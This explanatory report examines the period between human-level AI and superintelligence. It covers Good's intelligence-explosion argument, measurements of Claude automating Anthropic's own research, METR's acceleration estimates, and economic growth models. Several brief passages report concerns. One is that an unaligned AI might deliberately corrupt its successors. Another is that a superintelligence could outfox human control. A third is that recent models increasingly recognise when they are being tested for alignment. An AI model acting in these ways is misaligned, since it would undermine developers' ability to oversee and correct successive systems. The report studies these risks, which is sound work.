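# Between human-level AI and far smarter successors: what can be known, forecast and planned

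## What the interval is and why anyone would plan for it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long wanted to build a machine with the general mental abilities of a person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes this as a concrete target for the coming decade at many of the largest AI organisations. A company that owned such a machine could use it to design a better one, then use that one to design the next, until it had systems far more capable than any person or human organisation. The interval is the time between the first human-level AI and the first of those far more capable systems. It might last months or decades, or it might never end, if progress stalls somewhere above the human level.

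The worry predates most of the technology. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). Most later writers start from a mechanism proposed in 1965.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician from Turing's wartime codebreaking team, set the mechanism out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", by definition one that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The reasoning takes only a few lines:

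1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any human designer.
3. Human designers managed to build the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer could build a better machine.
4. That machine would be a better designer again, and so on down the line.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Several later writers quote the passage but leave out this condition. Despite this concern about control, Good's paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

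Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. The main dispute is over step 4, which Good left mostly implicit. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument as premises and a conclusion, and identifies the assumption behind this step as a "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. That might be false, because intelligence might have a ceiling, or cleverer systems might be no better as designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation leads to 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine would improve on the last, but intelligence would never rise much more than a fifth above its starting point. Good's argument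 therefore shows that an explosion is possible, but not that one would happen or how fast it would be. Genewein and colleagues point out that even fully automated AI research would still need time, computing power and energy for its experiments.

Chalmers adds another qualification, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Because disinclination and prevention are decisions, people keep some say in whether the explosion occurs, even on a version of the argument that Chalmers finds plausible.

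Writers today usually use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The word "self" is slightly misleading, because a system might rewrite its own files but might equally build an entirely new system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) counts both, along with cases in which humans still do nearly all the work. A successor is any later AI system that an earlier one helped to design, train or test.

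In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, likens the process to a family line in which people ask an AI for a child, then ask that child for a child of its own. Somebody has to define a "better" child, and Zittrain suggests that people might leave each generation to refine the standard for the next. After a few generations, the descendants could then differ a good deal from their ancestors. This is one reason it matters so much here that AI systems are aligned, meaning that their goals and conduct are those their developers or users intend. Good's four steps don't guarantee that a more capable successor is also aligned, which is presumably why Good added the condition about docility.

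### Where the interval begins and ends

Genewein and colleagues call human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as good as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains. AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go, but it is not a superintelligence because it can only play Go.

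Any definition relative to human performance is awkward because people get more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, a group of people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the comparison group as tens of thousands of expert-level people, well coordinated, who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. That is about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. By this definition, a superintelligence reliably outperforms such a group and finishes sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. If the group has 20,000 experts, the superintelligence matches 200,000 years of expert labour in a year or less.

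The definition sets a deliberately high bar, so a system that equalled human experts in every field without exceeding them would still fall inside the interval. A superintelligence need not be a single mind, since it could consist of millions of copies of a system working in parallel. The definition also does not imply unlimited power. Provably perfect chess, for instance, requires a search too large even for very advanced computers, so a superintelligence could only play extremely well. Chalmers had earlier drawn the line at a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, but it is hard to see how anyone would check whether a system had reached that point.

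The interval has no sharp start or end. Genewein and colleagues base their terms on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Intelligence is a continuum on that scale, but real systems improve unevenly across tasks, and researchers call their abilities "jagged". Suppose a system programs better than most professionals, writes letters about as well as the median person, and loses track of any project that lasts more than a week. Whether it has reached the human level depends on which tasks are included and how many of them count as "most". The DeepMind report describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and predicts that the first human-level AI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. Informed people can therefore disagree about whether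 the interval has begun.

The far end of the interval is no clearer. Running the comparison would require limiting 20,000 experts to 2010 equipment for a decade, which nobody will do, and building a practical test of general superhuman ability remains an open problem.

Chalmers shows that Good's loop can run without general intelligence. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill that a system can use to create more skilled programmers. In principle, the loop could start in a system whose overall intelligence is far below the human level. It might therefore begin before anyone agrees that human-level AI exists, so a plan that takes effect "once human-level AI arrives" has no clear trigger.

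### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much of the writing about this period uses the word "singularity". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine senses of the word. Much confusion comes from treating three ideas as one.

One meaning of "singularity" is mathematical and refers to a quantity going to infinity in a finite time. Chalmers quotes an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Under ordinary exponential growth, such as doubling every year, a quantity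 becomes enormous but is still finite on every date.

Another meaning of "singularity" is a point past which prediction fails. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term, reasoned that people cannot foresee a world shaped by minds greater than their own. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explains that he chose the word by analogy with physics, to describe a place where the rules profoundly change, and adds that nothing there has to become infinite.

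The remaining meaning is very fast change, such as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months. That requires neither an infinity nor a total loss of foresight. Below, "intelligence explosion" means this kind of acceleration.

A curve that goes to infinity on some date doesn't make everything after that date unknowable, though people often infer the second meaning from the first. In 1960, for example, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to about two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation's forecasts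 for the 1970s and 1980s came closer than many demographers' projections. From about 1993, actual population fell below the curve, partly because birth rates had declined, and the date has now passed without incident.

The infinity was a property of the equation. It marked a time by which the equation had to stop describing the world, but did not show what people would be able to foresee after that. Ord interprets the singularities in models of AI progress the same way, as marking where a model must break down, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity.

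Prediction can fail even if growth never becomes infinite. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line and eventually passes the fixed level of human intelligence. If smarter minds are hard to predict, the difficulty begins when machines pass that level. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky notes that the strong forms of these ideas conflict, because someone who extends a smooth curve of progress to predict when future inventions will arrive cannot also hold that the future after smarter-than-human AI is absolutely unpredictable.

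Taking the idea of infinite growth literally leads to bad planning. Sandberg complains that some critics dismiss the whole subject because infinite quantities are physically impossible. Others may give up on planning because a line on a graph goes vertical. Planners have to account for very fast change and some loss of foresight, though how much is a separate question.

### The planning problem

During the interval, or shortly before it, people will have to decide whether an AI system may design its successor, how much checking should come first, and who controls the result. Some of these choices may be hard to reverse, and the people making them will know less about the consequences than anyone who comes later, because they will never have seen a superintelligence. The combination creates the planning problem, since people could learn by trial and error if the choices were easy to reverse,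 and an irreversible step would be much less frightening if its consequences were well understood.

Ord gives several reasons to expect the combination. Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or public understanding. It would also allow bigger jumps between releases, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A single unaligned AI might deliberately corrupt all its successors. A developer's lead of a few months over its rivals could grow into a decisive one. Any of these could produce lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once established.

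Zittrain suggests that even if there are ways to turn back, people might not want to use them, because cheap superintelligence would offer advances that would be hard, and some would say immoral, to refuse. Zittrain also says that a superintelligence would by definition be able to outfox people, but concedes the sceptic's reply that an argument from definition may assume its conclusion.

Genewein and colleagues leave room for the view that AI is a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. In that case, trial and error would be enough. Zittrain once championed this approach for the internet as the "procrastination principle", which means moving ahead and dealing with problems as they appear, but he is much less certain of it for AI. Vinge raises the opposite concern, that a transition that took less than 100 hours and gave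 no obvious warning might be beyond any rational planning. Planning during the interval would therefore be worth most if events moved too fast for trial and error but slowly enough for people to act, and nobody knows whether they will.

Chalmers argues that the stakes justify planning despite that uncertainty. An intelligence explosion could bring a cure for every known disease or the end of the human race, so even a small chance of one is reason to ask how to influence the outcome. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that any particular plan would help, and a bad plan could be hard to reverse. One modest alternative is deferral, or leaving a decision until more capable AI can help with it, but this works only for decisions that will still be open by then.

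Planning for the interval depends first on some questions of fact. How much of the work on their successors do AI systems already do, and how long might the interval last? How good are the forecasts, and can people say anything reliable about systems that outthink them? The other questions are about what to do. Can people trust each generation of AI to build the next? Which decisions can wait for smarter systems? Who could set the pace of AI development, and how? If superintelligence arrives, could human institutions govern it?

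## How AI systems help build their successors today

AI companies follow much the same cycle for each new model. Researchers choose a question, write code, run experiments and judge the results. They use the ideas that work in a large training run, testers examine the resulting model, and staff then use it in the next cycle. In 2023, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems at the leading companies now write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people still make most of the decisions about what to try and which results to trust.

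Most of the public measurements come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the fullest account of the separate steps. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the figures, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public.

### One trip round the loop

People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Anthropic compares the levels of the work to stages of a career, in which a new employee fixes a button that someone else reported as broken, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude does well at the first two levels, where someone else supplies the goal, and much worse at the third.

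Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on its own researchers' work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models received the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

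The researcher had made a mistake at each of those 129 moments, which made it easier for the models to suggest something better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If 64 and 20 percent held for research in general, the model would choose better than the researcher more often than not only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's moves were mistakes. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments.

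Coding is the step that people have come closest to handing over to AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the most open-ended coding tasks Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many of Anthropic's staff, but not all, think Claude's code is now about as good as a person's. In March METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, studied AI-written code changes that had already passed software projects' automated tests. But METR's *Notes* reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

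Claude is strongest at running experiments when someone else has set the goal and the scoring rules. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as the speed-up of a real training run. Agents have also carried out a whole AI safety project, designing every experiment, after people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

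According to Anthropic's figures from September 2026, Claude did 1 percent of research work with only high-level supervision in March and 26 percent in August. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes a similar change, from almost none early in the year to about a quarter by August. People were still more closely involved in most of the work.

AI also helps judge results. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People review code too, but Claude now writes it faster than they can read it, so human review has become a bottleneck. People also decide which research findings to trust and when to abandon an approach. Copies of Claude scored the work behind both the 76 percent figure and the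 test on detours, and if they have the same blind spots as the models they scored, those results are too high.

Outsiders know least about the main training run. In one maintenance example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. That would normally take a person two or three days, but it is a more limited task than deciding how to train a frontier model. METR later studied the company from the inside. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, it concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. His statement is reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

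Testing the finished model has become harder as models have improved. Scores on one benchmark, in which a model must reproduce published research, rose from about 20 percent to nearly full marks in fifteen months, so it no longer distinguishes between strong models. AI agents do some of the checking. In a November study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers had agents review 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models increasingly recognise whether they are being tested for alignment or capability, often because the setting looks fake. People still decide what a model must pass and whether to release it.

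Staff start using a new model before its public release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, and its employees were using the most capable of them while the public had only weaker ones. Public models therefore reflect an earlier stage of AI-assisted development than the one under way inside the company.

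### From more code to faster research

AI could do most of the work of research without making it much faster, because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can at most double their output, provided the other half takes as long as before.

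So what does eight times as much code imply? Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, works through the question in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). Kwa starts with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is everything else researchers produce, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β to one half, holds N fixed and multiplies C by eight. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

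The formula assumes that code can stand in for other research work to a moderate degree. If it can't, Kwa calculates, researchers would spend less of their time coding. For code output to have risen eightfold, AI must then have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the time saved would raise research output 2.75 times. If code is instead a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, an hour of coding would be only about four times as productive, and research output would rise 3.1 times. The answers are close because the effects happen to nearly cancel when code output rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4.

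The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they used AI, with a wide margin of error. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times after correcting for this and for AI helping less with the most important code. People also use AI to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times for an individual researcher and says that others at METR disagree.

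Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI labour doesn't supply. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Under this rule, if each researcher gets 2.8 times as much done, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, each researcher would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

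Employees give much higher numbers. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's researchers said in February 2026 that the model they then used doubled their productivity. In March, the median answer among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, informal polls on the company's chat system gave about twelve times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes two possible meanings of "four times". In the stronger sense, AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

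There is good reason to discount such answers. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points. Those developers had less experience with AI and worse tools than developers have today, so 40 points is not a reliable correction for today's answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not equal the gain for the whole company.

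METR (2026) tried to settle the matter with a new randomised trial, but more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers whom AI helps most were probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit. METR concluded that the result was unreliable.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve and then ask why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with data that companies normally keep secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of test scores, computing power,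 headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

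Anthropic's computing power was growing both before and after October 2025, so it could explain the steeper line only if its growth had sped up. METR is confident that such a speed-up was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although it thinks other causes probably played a large part at the start, in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that 80 percent. METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and says much of that evidence was open to more than one reading. McCandlish defends the cuts by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, but the cuts mean that the public can examine the rise in test scores and must rely on METR for most of the explanation. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown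 Calls* reports that METR's own team did not fully agree.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

Others have read the public scores differently. Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's point that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and that a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) similarly fits the points quite well with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. Both readings leave some acceleration, but less than METR's central figure. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, perhaps because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

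The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more awkward challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that the rate of improvement rose by 90 percent. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 speedup was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. Nobody attributed the first speedup to AI labour, because the coding agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same training method more than a year later.

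This would explain a single change of slope even if the loop contributed nothing. If AI labour is the main cause, however, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, and one year of scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Rodriguez includes a reply from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, that METR didn't rely mainly on the scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give its estimate some weight, but sceptics can't check that evidence for themselves.

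Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers for METR to be right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Suppose computing power used to supply four points of progress a year and better methods six. To double the total to twenty while computing power still supplies four, methods would have to supply sixteen, or 2.7 times as many as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, and Cotra estimates that this means about four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

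Ten is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra finds the match striking. It is much higher than Kwa's estimate of 2.5. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026, before the newest internal models, and assumed that AI helped only with coding. Cotra's figure also depends on AI having caused the doubling. If the true gain in labour is closer to Kwa's estimate, something else must explain part of METR's result.

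### Anthropic's own threshold

The factor of two also matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. By Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which described a factor above two as plausible and included an indicator from which METR calculated 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already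 crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. A finding of dramatic acceleration brings extra safety obligations, but investors might well welcome it, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan.

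### The gap in research judgement

Nearly all of these measurements favour tasks with a clear right answer. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Choosing what to research is one such task. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Kwa quotes, that the acceleration was concentrated in carrying out engineering work and not in research judgement. Todd reports an internal survey that asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it could, and four thought it would have an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around the model. Nobody thought that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could do so.

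One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's June account, thought people's remaining advantage was seeing the bigger picture beyond the immediate task. The survey was small, and the gap may have narrowed since, because it predates the internal models that METR examined in the autumn. But only one researcher in 18 would call Mythos Preview a substitute for a beginner, so its 64 percent on detours is weak evidence that models have caught up with good researchers.

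It is less clear how much this gap will slow the loop. Anthropic argues that big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. Even without better judgement, Claude could let each researcher direct far more work. Anthropic also thinks models may eventually acquire judgement, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

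The first part of this argument is persuasive for a limited speed-up, but it doesn't remove the bottleneck. Anthropic's staff already have more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. When experiments are easy to set up but computing power is still scarce, choosing experiments well matters more, and that is the work people still do best.

### Where the world stands in the interval

AI systems now help with every step of building their successors, but no public evidence shows one that can complete the whole process without people. Anthropic said in June that it had not reached that point, and METR heard in October that AI was still speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs of a larger independent role to come.

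It is harder to say whether the interval has begun. Anthropic compares Claude with skilled researchers, but human-level AI only has to match the median person. Most people couldn't direct AI research either, so Claude could be weak at it and still have reached human level. The end of the interval looks further off, because a superintelligence would have to outdo whole organisations of experts, and in Anthropic's June account Claude still fell well short of individual people at choosing goals. On this evidence, the world is somewhere near the start of the interval, perhaps already inside it. The loop has probably begun to speed up AI progress at Anthropic, though outsiders can estimate the speed-up only roughly, at between a little and threefold.

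## How long the interval could last

A single doubling in the pace of AI research would shorten the interval but would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Better AI supplies more research labour, which speeds up progress, but researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more labour than the last. Most estimates of how fast an intelligence explosion could go start from an equation economists already had for these two opposing effects.

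### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. Ord writes it as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much AI work. dA/dt is how fast A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

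In most fields, L is a number of people. If AI does all the research, L is instead the number of AI researchers that the available computers can run, which is computing power, C, times efficiency, A. Replacing L with C × A gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A turns this into a growth rate, g, which is what people usually mean by the pace of progress:

g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. When λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise.

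Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so that r is 1.5 (Ord's exponent would be 1.2), and software starts out improving threefold a year. The time until progress is ten times as fast is 0.9/((λ−β) × g₀), where g₀ is the starting growth rate, here the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. This takes about 4.1 years, by which time the software is 100,000 times as efficient as at the start. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite about five months later.

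Swapping the two values gives an r of 0.67. The growth rate then halves over the first four and a half years and keeps falling. The software still becomes about 32 times as efficient in those four and a half years, so progress with r below 1 slows gradually rather than stopping.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r directly for a fully automated AI company, because none exists. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) instead rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 analysis of the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed AI development, progress would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

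That is much sooner than the 4.1 years in the example above, even though their average r is slightly lower, at about 1.4. One reason is that the gap between λ and β is larger. The ratio of the two determines whether progress accelerates, but the gap determines how sharply. The supplement to their paper gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a gap of 0.39, compared with 0.2 in the example. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 76 percent as long as the one before, instead of 87 percent. Their first doubling is also quicker, at 4.5 months instead of about seven.

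A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, while economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of about 17. That is still fast, so the high λ matters less than the uncertainty about r, whose 90 percent interval extends below 1 in two of the three research areas.

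The historical figures may also be too high, because they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly and some software improvements help only on bigger computers. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that would have helped at any scale. If computing power stopped growing, software might improve much more slowly than the historical figures suggest.

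Other errors run in the opposite direction. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, gains in capability are worth more than these estimates imply.

Tadepalli's own estimate of r, which draws partly on how fast AI has been getting cheaper to run, is 1.07. Tadepalli also lists other published figures, including 0.83 for computer chess. Together, the estimates lean slightly towards acceleration, but r would have to fall below 1 eventually because software can't improve for ever.

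### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made all the AI researchers better. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it changes what an intelligence explosion can look like.

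Write Tₙ for the length of round n, and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the times add up to a finite total, infinitely many generations fit within that period, and capability passes every level as long as their total improvement has no limit.

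Infinitely many generations of AI can fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the times still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters little to whether ability reaches infinity in a finite time. A system that gained a single point per generation would do so if its generation times kept halving, while one that squared its abilities every month never would.

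The computers that double in speed after two years, then one year, then six months meet both conditions. Ord traces that example to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning. If every doubling must take at least three months, the doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 years and so on. After four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, these computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows 16-fold every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, although it would still raise speed about a millionfold in five years.

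Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that a round of AI improvement can take. Some improvements, such as changes to the instructions and tools around a model, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of how AI gets better. A better training method takes months to produce results, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to pass through three phases. Growth would speed up as AI replaces people in the work of improving AI, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

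The theorem's practical use is to show what would limit the speed of growth, since hardly anyone expected the infinity it rules out. If generation time has a minimum and each generation brings a fixed proportional gain, the growth rate rises only until generation time reaches that minimum. In the standard equation, by contrast, any accelerating process reaches infinity in a finite time, so a forecaster who sees growth speeding up might expect it to keep doing so.

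### What could slow the loop

The model already includes diminishing returns as β, and they can be severe. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that training that many more people takes years, whereas a company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computers off other work. This is a good answer for the thinking involved in research, but the extra copies would also need to run experiments.

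In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only about 10 percent. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power from how companies responded when the relative price of the two changed. Their results were inconclusive, and depend heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be.

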